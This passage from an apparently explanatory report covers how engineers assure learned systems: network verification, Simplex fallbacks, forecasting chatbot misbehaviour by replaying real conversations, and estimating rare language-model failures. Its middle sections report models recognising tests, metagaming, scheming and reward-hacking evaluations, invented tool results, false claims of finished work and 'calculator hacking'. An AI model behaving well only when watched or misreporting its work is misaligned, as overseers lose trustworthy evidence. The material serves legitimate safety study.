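A brake controller might need the detector to report every pedestrian less than 50 metres away within half a second, with the position correct to within a metre. To guarantee this, engineers would need an exact description of a pedestrian, which the DENSO researchers replaced with test images. The description would have to cover cases such as a cyclist pushing a bicycle, or a child whose legs are the only part visible beneath a parked van. If someone could write it as a formula for images, the formula could detect pedestrians itself, and the car would hardly need a learned detector.

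The assumptions are just as hard to state, since no list of road conditions is complete. The car would also have to detect when an assumption no longer held. Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026), in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, argue that a detector that outputs "pedestrian" should also give its evidence, the place and time for which the result is valid, an estimate of uncertainty, and the conditions in which it is likely to be reliable. When those conditions fail, they argue, it should output "unknown". The controller then needs a safe response to "unknown", and braking hard at every doubtful shadow would itself be dangerous.

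Engineers can replace the guarantee with a detection rate, but the rate depends on the mix of conditions, as the winter evenings showed. A rate of 88% is also not enough for a controller designed on the assumption that the detector finds every pedestrian, so the controller's contract must allow for missed pedestrians, including those missed in many images in a row.

### How large a network can engineers verify?

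The networks in the 2026 competition had from a few hundred to 138 million parameters. The winning program settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track. The runner-up, Vibecheck, settled 3,108. Its developers built it in two months with an AI coding agent.

The number of parameters is a poor measure of how hard a verification problem is. Some networks had as many as 67 million parameters but only two inputs. The problems for the largest network, an image classifier, ranged from altering a single pixel to altering all of them. The vision transformers, which use the same basic design as large language models, had only two or three layers and about 70,000 parameters, whereas language models can have billions.

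For image networks, the usual property is that the label stays the same when no pixel changes by more than a small amount. On a set of harder problems for networks with 2.5 to 3.8 million parameters, the best program settled 160 of 200. Developers can train networks to make such proofs easier, but this makes the networks less accurate. One of these networks labels 84% of small test pictures correctly. For 66% of the pictures, a program proved that the label is right and stays right when pixels change by up to 2/255 of their range. For a similar network trained to withstand changes of up to 8/255, the figures are 57% and 35%.

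These properties are precise enough for a proof, but they cover little of how pedestrians' appearance changes. A pedestrian who turns round or steps behind a lamp post changes many pixels by far more than 8/255.

The competition also had twelve closed-loop problems, in which one network combined a controller, a model of how the controlled system moves, and a test for safe states. The programs had to decide whether every state that passes the test leads to another that passes. A proof of this is the step-by-step argument that ACAS Xu lacked. Three programs settled all twelve problems, proving six and refuting six. However, the networks had at most about 4,000 parameters, and each system's state consisted of two to six numbers.

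The verification programs also make mistakes. Ladner and colleagues recorded 94 results from the fourth-placed program that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample. They hope to eventually require proofs that a separate program can check.

### Combining proofs with tests

Engineers can use contracts without proving every one of them. Vin, Horowitz and colleagues (2025), in *ScenicProver*, present a tool that accepts a proof, a set of simulated tests or a stated assumption as evidence for a contract, and calculates what the combination supports. If one contract holds with probability at least p₁ and another with probability at least p₂, both hold with probability at least

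p₁ + p₂ − 1

As with parts in series, this bound does not require failures to be independent. But the tool multiplies the confidence levels of the pieces of evidence, which assumes that those pieces are independent. Two results at 99.9% confidence give a combined result at 99.8%.

Vin and colleagues' first example is a simulated car with automatic emergency braking. It measures the distance to the car ahead with a radar, a laser and a learned camera system, and uses the middle of the three readings. They assume that the radar is accurate when the car ahead is wide enough, and that the laser is accurate when there is no rain or snow. If both are accurate, the middle reading is too, whatever the camera's reading, because it either comes from one of them or lies between them. No guarantee about the camera is therefore needed when both conditions hold, which is in 35% of the simulated situations.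 The tool runs all of its tests in the other 65%.

After eight hours, it shows with 99.8% confidence that the car keeps its distance in at least 94.59% of situations. Testing the whole car for the same time supports a lower bound of only 91.55%. For a drone flying along a wall in the wind, the lower bounds are 99.81% and 99.61%, respectively. This halves the upper bound on the drone's failure rate, but it is still about 2 in 1,000.

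The improvement depends on the manufacturers' guarantees. If a radar is less accurate than promised, the 35% of situations that seemed safest may not be safe, and nobody tested them. The percentages also apply only to the simulator and its chosen mix of situations, and Vin and colleagues leave the difference between simulation and reality for later work.

Zheng and colleagues propose a similar combination for systems that contain very large models. They note that a verified property of a model is useful only if engineers can connect it to a requirement for the whole system. They would use the large models to describe the scene and suggest specifications, and apply formal proofs to the smaller components and interfaces around those models. Their October 2026 article is a research agenda, and they list combining different kinds of evidence as one of the unsolved problems.

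### A small controller in reserve

Engineers can also avoid verifying the learned controller by using the Simplex architecture, which Zheng and colleagues recommend. The learned controller normally operates the system while a monitor tracks the system's state. If the system approaches danger, the monitor switches control to a simpler controller that engineers have verified.

Engineers need no guarantee about the learned controller's decisions if the monitor always acts while the simple controller can still succeed. For example, a car travelling at 20 metres per second towards a stationary obstacle, with brakes that slow it at 8 metres per second squared, needs 20² / (2 × 8), or 25 metres, to stop. If the handover takes half a second, the car covers another 10 metres, so the monitor must act when the obstacle is at least 35 metres away, with some extra room in case the learned controller accelerates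 during the handover.

Vin and colleagues' car has a simple verified fallback of this kind. They proved that a filter overrides the learned controller and brakes fully whenever the measured distance is too short. The safety argument therefore doesn't depend on the learned controller, but it still depends on learned perception, because the filter relies on the measured distance and cannot help if perception misses the obstacle.

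The method also needs a safe action that the fallback can always take. A car can usually stop, but an aeroplane has to keep flying, so its fallback would need a closed-loop proof like the one Bak and Tran attempted.

### What aviation authorities ask for

DO-178C, which does not accept failure rates for software, relies on tracing code to requirements. Engineers cannot trace a network's parameters this way, because no single parameter implements a particular requirement. In 2024 the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published guidance on machine learning that assists people or works in a team with them. The guidance extends the V-model with a process called learning assurance, which requires developers to define the operating conditions, show that the training and test data represent them, and verify both the trained model and the version installed in the aircraft. In November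 2025 EASA opened a consultation on more formal guidance.

In its 2024 roadmap, the FAA distinguishes systems that stop learning before they enter service from systems that continue to learn, and favours gradual introduction, starting with low-risk uses. Neither the roadmap nor EASA's 2024 guidance gives a complete method for showing that a network like those in ACAS Xu will prevent collisions.

EASA also worked with the aircraft supplier Collins Aerospace on a 2023 report about using formal proofs in learning assurance. Collins gave the verification competition three networks that predict how long a part such as a bearing or pump will last. Seven programs settled all 62 problems about them, such as whether a prediction stays stable when sensor readings change slightly. Maintenance planning is a much easier case than collision avoidance, because the prediction goes to people who schedule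 repairs and does not immediately change the aircraft's course.

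## Replaying real conversations to predict a chatbot's misbehaviour

A chatbot such as ChatGPT runs on a language model far larger than the networks in collision-avoidance systems, and nobody has a precise specification of a good reply. Developers therefore test each new model on a collection of prompts before release and count the bad answers. They usually choose prompts likely to cause trouble, writing some by hand and taking others from past conversations in which an earlier model misbehaved. Such prompts reveal weaknesses, but their mix is very different from the operational profile, so the results are a poor guide to how often the model will misbehave in use. The collection also covers only the uses somebody thought to include.

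*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, June 2026) reports figures from OpenAI that show how much failure rates on hard prompts can differ from those in real use. On hard prompts, GPT-5.4 produced forbidden depictions of violence 16.9% of the time and forbidden sexual content 6.7% of the time. In real use, the rates were about 14 and 110 per 100,000 replies. The test rate was thus about 1,200 times the real rate for violence and 60 times for sexual content, so no single conversion factor would have worked for both. Violence was also the more common of the two in the tests, although it was the rarer in real use.

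### Models that recognise a test

A language model can detect cues that a prompt is a test, even though nobody programmed it to look for them. Researchers call this evaluation awareness. If the model behaves better when it detects such cues, the results describe only its behaviour in tests. Bolts don't have this problem, because a bolt in a testing machine breaks at the same load as an identical bolt in a bridge. Ordinary software behaves differently in a test only if somebody programs it to, as Volkswagen did with diesel cars that cut their emissions during official tests.

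Suppose a model misbehaves in 1 in 100 conversations that it takes to be real and in 1 in 10,000 that it takes to be tests. If it recognises 99% of test prompts, its failure rate in testing is

0.99 × 0.0001 + 0.01 × 0.01 ≈ 0.0002

If it mistakes 5% of real conversations for tests, its failure rate in use is

0.05 × 0.0001 + 0.95 × 0.01 ≈ 0.0095

The real rate is nearly 50 times the measured one, and running more tests would only measure the wrong rate more precisely.

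Williams and colleagues measured evaluation awareness in GPT-5.2, a model from December 2025. They showed complete transcripts to a separate copy of the model and asked it whether each came from a test or from real use. They also had monitors read the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it answers. One monitor looked for explicit statements by the model that its alignment was being tested, meaning whether it behaves as its developers intend. Another looked for metagaming, any reasoning about how overseers will judge the model.

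| Source of the conversations | Classified as a test when asked | Reasoning mentions an alignment test | Metagaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real use | 5.4% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Replayed real conversations | 5.1% | 0.007% | 0.08% |
| Tests for scheming (covertly working against the developers) | 99.99% | 26.8% | 61.9% |
| Tests for reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how a task is scored) | 100% | 1.2% | 76.0% |
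| SWE-Bench, a set of programming tasks | 100% | 0% | 29.1% |
| AIME, a mathematics competition | 99.9% | 0% | 1.5% |

The classifier relied largely on obvious format features, such as exam-style questions or a request to produce a file called solution.py. Many of the real conversations it mistook for tests involved users who were trying out the model or wanted help with schoolwork.

A model that can identify a test when asked may not think about it otherwise. The classifier recognised practically all the samples from the scheming tests as tests, but GPT-5.2 mentioned an alignment test in only about a quarter of them. Almost all of those mentions came from one of the fifteen scheming tests, on sabotage of safety evaluations, which supplied more than half of the samples. In eight of the others, the monitor found no mention. Williams and colleagues also had a monitor rate how strongly metagaming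 influenced the model's decisions, from 0 to 100. The average was 51 in the scheming tests, 73 in the reward-hacking tests and below 0.1 in real use. These ratings depend on what the model writes in its reasoning, and they don't show how it would have behaved without the cues.

### Testing by operational profile

John Musa, an engineer at AT&T Bell Laboratories, developed a way to make software tests resemble real use. Engineers list the operations that users perform, estimate how often each occurs, and draw test cases in those proportions. If 2% of the requests to a telephone exchange are for conference calls, 2% of the tests are for conference calls as well.

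Nobody could write such a list for a chatbot, whose users ask about everything from tax forms to grief. But the developer has records of what they asked the previous model, and a random sample of those records contains each kind of request in roughly the right proportion. Williams and colleagues use this in a method they call deployment simulation:

1. They choose user messages at random from recent conversations with the old model. They keep each conversation up to that message and delete everything after it.
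2. The new model writes the next reply, in an environment as close as possible to the real service.
3. An automated audit searches the replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed yet.
4. They add any new kinds to the list and fix the instructions for grading each one. Another language model, GPT-5 Thinking, then grades the replies. The share it marks as misbehaviour is the forecast.
5. After release, the same grader judges real replies from the new model, and they compare the rates with the forecast.

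The final step makes the forecast checkable, which is unusual for a safety test, but it does not check the grader. If the grader misses half of all harassment both before and after release, the forecast and the outcome can agree while the true rate is twice as high. The method also simulates only one reply per conversation, so it leaves out how users react to the new model. Williams and colleagues tried simulating several turns in preliminary experiments and found no meaningful improvement.

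### How good were the forecasts?

The study used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. About 700,000 came from GPT-5.4, and about 200,000 each from GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. Williams and colleagues forecast 20 kinds of misbehaviour for each of the three later models, using conversations with the model before it. Eleven kinds concerned harmful content, such as hate, or harmful effects on users, such as encouraging emotional dependence. The other nine included inventing tool results and claiming to have finished work the model had not done.

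The team made the forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 retrospectively. For GPT-5.4, they registered forecasts on 6 March 2026, before its release. They then made the simulation more realistic and registered new forecasts on 20 April. By then the model was already in use, but nobody on the team had looked at the outcomes.

Across all 60 forecasts, the logarithms of the predicted and observed rates had a correlation of 0.91. On a logarithmic scale, a twofold error counts the same for rare and common behaviours. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), a shorter account of the study, puts the median error at a factor of 1.5.

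These figures are less impressive than they sound, because some kinds of misbehaviour are always much more common than others. GPT-5.4 presented invented facts about 150 times as often as it remarked that it was in a test. Assuming that GPT-5.4 would behave like GPT-5.2 would have predicted most of that pattern. Calculated from the published rates for GPT-5.4, the correlation is about 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for this forecast of no change, and both have a median error of a factor of about 1.5.

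Predicting whether a behaviour will become more or less common is a harder test. Williams and colleagues could compare the simulation with OpenAI's hard prompts in nine categories of forbidden content. In 13 cases, the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of them (92%) and the hard prompts in seven (54%). Three of the hard prompts' six errors concerned extremism, where the failure rate measured on those prompts was 0.0% for every model and so could not show a change. Without extremism, the simulation was right in nine of ten cases and the hard prompts in seven. Across all nine categories, with smaller changes included, the simulation was right in 20 of 27 cases and the hard prompts in 16.

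### The forecast of no change

Overall, the simulation did not beat the forecast of no change. It was closer for 11 of the 20 behaviours, but its average score was slightly worse, and the test for an advantage gave a p-value of 0.66. The table shows some of the results for GPT-5.4.

| Behaviour, per 100,000 replies | GPT-5.2 in use (forecast of no change) | Simulation's forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in use |
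|---|---|---|---|
| Misstating or inventing the results of tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Presenting invented facts as true | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

In calculator hacking, the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as though it had searched for something. The simulation predicted that this behaviour would nearly disappear, but it tripled, to 21 times the forecast.

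Williams and colleagues point out that many rates hardly changed between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, which favours the forecast of no change. The simulation was closer than that forecast for eight of the 11 behaviours whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but for only three of the other nine. They regard the large changes as the important ones for a decision about release, but a developer does not know beforehand which rates will change. The developer can see only where the simulation's forecast differs from the current rate. For GPT-5.4, it differed by a factor of at least 1.5 in eight categories, and in three of these (harassment, invented facts and calculator hacking) the real rate moved in the opposite direction to the forecast.

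The results on direction were better partly because Williams and colleagues compared the new model's simulated rate with the old model's, so any error that affected both simulations equally cancelled out. A developer can make the same comparison before release, so the method seems better suited to warning that a behaviour is getting worse than to predicting how common it will be.

In six of nine categories, the simulation also predicted GPT-5.4's rates better than an estimate from the hard prompts did. The p-value was 0.047, but Williams and colleagues don't treat this as confirmation, because they had corrected a mistake in the hard-prompt estimates after seeing the outcomes. With the original March forecasts, the p-value would have been 0.13.

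### Where the errors came from

The error in the predicted rate of calculator hacking is too large to be due to chance. In 200,000 conversations, a rate of 1.7 per 100,000 means three or four cases, while the real rate would have produced about 70. Either users made different requests of GPT-5.4 than they had of GPT-5.2, or the model behaved differently in the simulation than in real use.

Williams and colleagues separated these explanations by also replaying GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4. If the simulated environment were perfect, this replay would reproduce the real rates, so any difference between the replayed and real rates must come from the environment. The difference between this replay and the original forecast must come from the conversations, because both use the same model and environment.

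The largest errors came mainly from the environment. With a perfect environment, no forecast would have been wrong by more than a factor of about 2.5. The forecast for calculator hacking was wrong by a factor of 21, so the environment must account for a factor of at least eight. Tools are one source of such errors, since a web search today may return different results from a search last month. But Williams and colleagues suspect the main cause was that they had generated the replies with different software from the system that serves ChatGPT's users. They have since corrected this.

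Encouragingly, the conversations mattered less. The mix of driving conditions can double a car's missed pedestrians, but ChatGPT's users apparently changed their requests little from one release to the next. Even much older conversations were useful. Williams and colleagues repeated the forecasts with 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024, when people were using GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44, but in 64% of comparisons the replays correctly showed which of two models would misbehave less, compared with 50% for guessing. Outside researchers could therefore make rough forecasts without OpenAI's private records.

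These results cover ordinary chat over a few months. Williams and colleagues warn that they do not show how well the method would work after a large change in what a model can do. For example, if a new model can manage a user's bank account, the old conversations will contain no requests to do so.

### Replaying an agent's work

Replaying is harder when the model works as an agent. A coding agent may call tools hundreds of times in one task, and each result depends on files, networks and earlier actions. Developers often cannot rebuild that state exactly. They also cannot safely let an unreleased model act on live systems, because it might do the damage they are trying to predict.

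Williams and colleagues had another language model generate the tools' responses instead. They used about 120,000 tasks that OpenAI employees had given to Codex, the company's coding agent. The simulating model could consult the record of the original run, a copy of the code from that time, a database of earlier tool calls and their results, and network services that it could read but not change. A judge model was shown a real run and a simulated one and had to pick the real one. Without these aids, the judge mistook the simulated run for the real one 11.6% of the time. With all of them, it did so 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

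The judge and the simulator were both based on GPT-5.4, so the judge may have overlooked flaws that a different model would notice. The misbehaviour rates provide more direct evidence. When Williams and colleagues replayed GPT-5.4's own tasks, the rates were close to the real ones. Replays with GPT-5.5 predicted more misbehaviour in most categories.

### What the sample leaves out

The ChatGPT forecasts describe only part of the service's use. OpenAI left out users who had not allowed it to use their data to improve its models, as well as employees and business customers with Enterprise accounts. It also left out Temporary Chats, conversations with attached files, Codex, and requests from other companies' software. The excluded uses may have different failure rates. For example, people might choose a Temporary Chat for subjects they would rather not have on record.

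Rare behaviours are missing too. After GPT-5.4's release, the automated audit searched for new kinds of misbehaviour in the 700,000 real conversations and found none. To work out what this rules out, Williams and colleagues assumed that the audit notices any new kind that occurs at least ten times. They allowed for up to ten new kinds and accepted a 5% risk of missing any of them, which leaves 0.5% for each. The detection threshold is the rate θ at which

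P(fewer than 10 cases in 700,000) = 0.005

This gives θ = 0.00286%, or about one reply in 35,000. At that rate, the expected number of cases in the audit is 20, and only one sample in 200 would contain fewer than ten. The 3/n rule would give a much lower threshold, about one in 233,000, but it assumes that a single case is enough to detect the misbehaviour.

A service that sends a billion replies a day could produce some 28,000 cases a day of a behaviour just below the threshold for the audit after release. By the same calculation, an audit of 200,000 replayed conversations before release could rule out only behaviours more common than about one in 10,000.

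The assumption about the audit has little support so far, because the audit has had only one success, with a fairly common behaviour. Calculator hacking, which first appeared with GPT-5.1, was the only new kind of misalignment that OpenAI knew of in the ChatGPT conversations it studied. Williams and colleagues later ran the audit on a simulation of GPT-5.1's release, and it found the behaviour. A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations would have only about a one in ten chance of appearing in a sample of a million, so developers need other methods for very rare failures.

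### Anthropic's risk report and METR's review

Some safety claims concern events that have never happened. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, claimed that as of July 2026 the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment was low. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) supports this by arguing that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities, that the expected harm from their known misalignment is low, and that they are very unlikely to have severe, undetected misalignment that is present in all situations. It also argues that safeguards would probably mitigate most of the remaining dangers.

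METR, which evaluates AI models and their risks, assessed this argument in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed as a best guess that the risk was low, mainly because the models' capabilities were still limited rather than because alignment training or safeguards had worked. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version, they thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. They describe their review as relatively lightweight and based solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither.

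Better measurements of everyday misbehaviour would not have settled the risk of catastrophe. A catastrophe would require a capable model, an opportunity and a failure of the safeguards, perhaps in a situation that appears in no past conversation. A model that behaves well only when it expects to be checked would leave the same clean record as one that always behaves well. Anthropic lists as a limitation of its argument that evaluation awareness may be more common than it believes. Cotra (2026) writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to undermine human control, and that training may simply have taught models to do well on alignment tests.

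METR's reason for agreeing avoids this problem, because a model that cannot cause a catastrophe will not cause one, however it behaves. But the argument weakens as models become more capable, and developers will then need the evidence about alignment and safeguards that METR found inadequate.

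## Estimating language-model failures too rare to appear in tests

A failure that occurs once in a million replies would probably not appear in a replay of 200,000 conversations. But a service that answers a million queries a day should expect one such failure a day on average. If the failures are independent, the chance of at least one on any given day is

1 − (1 − 0.000001)^1,000,000 ≈ 63%

ChatGPT receives more than 2.5 billion messages a day, according to *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026). At that volume, a failure rate of one in a million would produce about 2,500 failures a day. By the 3/n rule, showing that the rate is lower than that would take three million replies without a failure. Researchers therefore either extrapolate from near misses or deliberately make the failure more common and correct the estimate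 accordingly.

### Measuring near misses

A language model writes its reply in short pieces called tokens, and usually draws each one at random from probabilities it has calculated. The same query can therefore get a refusal one time and a harmful answer another. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, call the chance that a query produces the unwanted behaviour the query's elicitation probability. A query that gets a hundred refusals in a row may have an elicitation probability of one in 1,000 or one in a trillion. The researchers can calculate the probability of a specific harmful sentence without sampling, by multiplying the probabilities of its tokens.

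Jones and colleagues, most of whom worked at Anthropic, convert each elicitation probability p into a score:

ψ = −ln(−ln p)

The score is −3.32 for one in a trillion, −1.93 for one in 1,000 and 0.37 for one half. Every score converts back into a probability between 0 and 1, so extrapolating the scores can never give an impossible result. The forecast has four steps:

1. Calculate the scores of all the test queries and keep the ten highest.
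2. For each of the ten, estimate S, the share of all queries that score at least as high. For the third-highest of 1,000 queries, S is about 3 in 1,000.
3. Fit a straight line, ln S = aψ + b.
4. Among n queries in use, the highest score should be roughly the one that a single query in n reaches. Setting S to 1/n gives −ln n = aψ + b, so the forecast is

ψ(n) = −(ln n + b) / a

Suppose that a developer tests 1,000 queries. On the fitted line, the tenth-highest query has an elicitation probability of one in 100 million and the highest has one in 10,000. The line then has a = −3.32 and b = −14.28, and gives these forecasts:

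| Number of queries | Highest score | Elicitation probability of the worst query |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | −2.91 | 1 in 100 million |
| 1,000 | −2.22 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10,000 | −1.53 | 1 in 100 |
| 100,000 | −0.83 | 1 in 10 |
| 1,000,000 | −0.14 | about 1 in 3 |

Among 1,000 test queries, the one most likely to fail might do so in 1 of every 10,000 replies. A single reply to each query would then almost certainly show no failure. If each tenfold increase in queries halves the number of zeros in that figure, the developer should expect the worst of 10,000 queries to fail in 1 of every 100 replies, and the worst of 100,000 to fail in 1 of every 10.

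### Why the tail might follow a straight line

The central limit theorem describes sums of many values. Extreme value theory describes the largest of many values, and its main result, the Fisher–Tippett–Gnedenko theorem, holds for a wide range of distributions. As the number of independent values grows, the distribution of the largest one, suitably rescaled, approaches one of three types of curve. For one of these, the Gumbel distribution, the chance that the largest value exceeds x is

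1 − e^(−ε), where ε = e^(−(x − μ)/β)

Here μ sets the position of the curve and β its width. When x is large, ε is small and 1 − e^(−ε) is almost equal to ε, so the logarithm of the chance is approximately −(x − μ)/β, a straight line in x.

The theorem does not determine which of the three curves applies to a model's scores, or how many queries it takes to get close to that curve. Jones and colleagues argue for the Gumbel curve by analogy with training, where the logarithm of a model's average error falls roughly in a straight line as the logarithm of the computing effort rises. Picking the worst of more and more queries is, like training, a kind of search. The analogy is a good reason to try the line, but only tests can show whether it works.

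### Forecasting 90,000 queries from 900

Jones and colleagues had a language model write 100,000 queries for each of 19 questions about dangerous chemicals and biological agents. They used a small set of queries to forecast how likely the worst query in a large set was to elicit harmful output, then calculated the true probability. When they used 900 queries to forecast the worst of 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the true probability for 86% of the misuse cases. Across all their tests of the worst query, which used 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the worst of 10,000 to 90,000, 72% of the forecasts were that close.

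The average error across those tests was 1.7 orders of magnitude. Even if the better 72% of forecasts were all off by a full factor of ten, the other 28% must have been off by a factor of more than 2,000 on average.

For comparison, the team also fitted a normal curve to all the scores and used it to calculate the highest score to expect. This log-normal method resembles a capability index because it infers the tail from the middle of the data. It underestimated the worst query's risk 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the straight line, and its average error was 2.4 orders of magnitude. Going from 100 to 1,000 test queries reduced the line's average error by 0.68 orders of magnitude but the normal curve's by only 0.08, which suggests that more data from the middle added little information about the tail.

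An unbiased method would underestimate the risk of failure half the time. The line did so in a third of the tests, so it tends to err towards caution but can still give false reassurance.

A service can also fail often even if no single query is especially likely to cause a failure. If 100,000 queries each have an elicitation probability of one in 50,000, the chance of at least one failure is 86%. Jones and colleagues also forecast this combined risk. Their average error was 1.3 orders of magnitude with the line and 2.5 with the normal curve.

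Most of these tests used the probability of one fixed sentence, although a model can give the same dangerous information in many different words. In a smaller and more realistic test, the team drew at least 100 replies to each of 10,000 queries from Claude 3.5 Haiku and searched them for a key term. The forecasts were right 75% of the time about whether any query would have more than a 50% chance of eliciting the term.

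### When the straight line fails

The forecast assumes that test queries come from the same distribution as queries in use, that the ten highest scores already belong to the tail, and that the tail stays straight beyond them. Extrapolating the failure rates of software bugs also relied on a line staying straight, but Jones and colleagues extended theirs by at most three orders of magnitude and could check the result. They suggest that developers could extend it to billions of queries, though nobody has checked it at that scale.

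Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, tried the method on real prompts labelled "toxic" in the WildChat collection. They scored each prompt by the probability that the reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters. In one example, which they chose for its large error, a forecast from 250 prompts to 2,050 was too low by a factor of about 60, even though the extrapolation was only eightfold.

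They divide the forecast error into three parts. The first is random noise in the highest test scores, which is the same for every model apart from its scale and usually makes the forecast too high. The second comes from the tail curving away from the line, which can make the forecast too high or too low. The third arises when the test set lacks a rare kind of input, which makes the forecast too low.

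Suppose that one query in 20,000 has an unusual format and that the model fails on half of these. A test of 1,000 queries has only a 5% chance of including one, while 100,000 queries in deployment would include about five. If the test includes none, the line would miss these failures even if it fit the ordinary queries perfectly.

Schwarzer and Niekum propose changing the model instead of the forecasting method. They repeatedly split a large set of training inputs into a small test set and a large "deployment" set, forecast the second from the first, and train the model to reduce the forecast's error. They apply a correction only when it lowers an input's risk score, so that the model doesn't become more predictable by becoming worse. In a game in which a model had to keep a password secret, the training reduced the forecast's squared error about 60-fold. On the toxic prompts, where they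 used a gentler version of the training, the median reduction was 3.3-fold. The approach is attractive because it makes a model easier to test, as an engineer might redesign a part so that an inspector can reach it. But kinds of input missing from the whole training set don't contribute to the error that the training reduces.

### Making a failure common and correcting for it

Calculating the probability of one given sentence is quick, but measuring how often a query gets any harmful answer normally takes many samples. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) asked five fairly small open models 313 harmful questions, without trying to trick them. Llama 3.1 8B's most likely reply was harmful for 1.6% of the questions, but 74% got at least one harmful reply when the team drew 10,000 replies to each. For Phi-4, the share rose from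 1% to 27%.

To avoid drawing so many replies, they use importance sampling. They make an altered copy of the model that gives harmful replies more often, sample from the copy, and weight each reply by how much more or less likely it was to come from the original. If p(x) and q(x) are the probabilities of reply x in the original and the copy, and h(x) is 1 for a harmful reply and 0 otherwise, the estimate from k replies is

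(1/k) × the sum of h(x) × p(x)/q(x)

The ratio p(x)/q(x) is called a likelihood ratio. Suppose there is only one harmful reply, which the original gives once in 10,000 times and the copy gives half the time. Its ratio is 0.0001/0.5, or 0.0002. If 52 of 100 replies from the copy are harmful, the estimate of the original's rate of harmful replies is 52 × 0.0002/100, or 1.04 in 10,000. A hundred replies from the original would most likely have contained no harmful reply.

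In this ideal case, a hundred samples give a standard error of 10%, while sampling from the original model would take a million to reach the same precision. The saving was much smaller in practice because a real model has many harmful replies with very different ratios. Angell and colleagues used 10 to 20 times fewer samples to match the estimates from 10,000 direct samples.

Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) stress in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* that the copy must also produce every important kind of harmful reply. Suppose the original gives two types of harmful reply, A and B, each once in 20,000 replies, so the true rate is one in 10,000. The copy gives A half the time but B only once in 100,000 replies. In about 99 out of 100 runs of 1,000 samples, B never appears and the estimate is about half the true rate. In the remaining run, a single B has a ratio of 5 and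 pushes the estimate to about 50 times the true rate. The estimates average to the true rate over many runs, but almost every run makes the original look safer than it is.

Angell and colleagues could check their method only where direct sampling also works. Some of their estimates are as low as five in a trillion, which is too low to confirm with 10,000 direct samples. The method also needs access to the model's parameters, and it relies on another model to decide which replies are harmful.

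### The same question in other words

Angell and colleagues next had a language model reword 309 of the questions in 25 ways each, without trying to trick the models being tested. The rewordings generally kept the meaning but could change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. For a question about spreading hostility to foreigners, Phi-4's estimated probability of a harmful answer rose from about one in a million with the original wording to 19% with the worst of the 25 rewordings. For Qwen2.5 7B, it rose from one in 5,000 to 45%.

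These are the largest of 25 changes, so a typical rewording affects the risk less. But a popular service receives many wordings of every common question, and the worst ones produce most of the failures. Rewordings are the closest thing text has to neighbouring inputs, and the risk rose about 200,000-fold between two of them. Unlike the limit for the steel shaft, a limit on how steeply the risk can change would be too loose to be useful if it allowed for such jumps, so testing one wording provides little assurance about another.

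Developers can instead treat the wordings as a distribution and sample from it. If a share F of wordings have an elicitation probability no higher than some limit, the chance that at least one of n independently chosen wordings exceeds the limit is

1 − Fⁿ

If F is 99%, a hundred wordings have a 63% chance of including at least one above the limit. Angell and colleagues estimated F from 30% of their 7,725 rewordings and predicted this chance well for the other 70%. But they split the rewordings at random, so rewordings of the same question probably ended up in both groups, which makes prediction easier than it would be for new questions.

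Sharp differences between inputs also help testers, because they concentrate failures where a search can find them. In *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) generated about 100,000 variants of each of several school mathematics problems by changing names and numbers. In one problem, 82% of a small OpenAI model's failures occurred when a certain fraction was 2/7. They counted a failure only when the majority of several answers was wrong. Using more answers made the clusters sharper, because voting removes accidental errors and leaves those the model makes every time.

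A tester who chooses variants at random needs about 10 million of them to measure a failure rate of one in 100,000 with a standard error of one in a million. Kim, Gu and colleagues instead learned which values tended to cause failures, tested those more often, and used likelihood ratios for the inputs to correct for this. Their method took up to 156 times fewer model runs. The same kind of correction could convert the results to a different operational profile, if the tests covered everything in it. But the researchers had a complete list of the values that could change, and nobody has such a list for ordinary conversation.

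### Reaching a rare failure in stages

Two papers from autumn 2026 avoid the altered copy. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, need only a model's replies, so they can test commercial models. They measured how often a model runs on for an extreme length, which wastes computing time. For Claude Sonnet 4.6 at high reasoning effort, they began with 1,000 artificial prompts. The longest tenth of the replies had at least 878 tokens. They varied the prompts behind those replies, kept only variations whose replies also reached 878 tokens, and again took the longest tenth, which began at 1,719. The next stage reached 8,118 tokens. In the last set, 33.5% of the replies reached the target of 20,000, so the estimated probability is

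0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.335 ≈ 3.4 in 10,000

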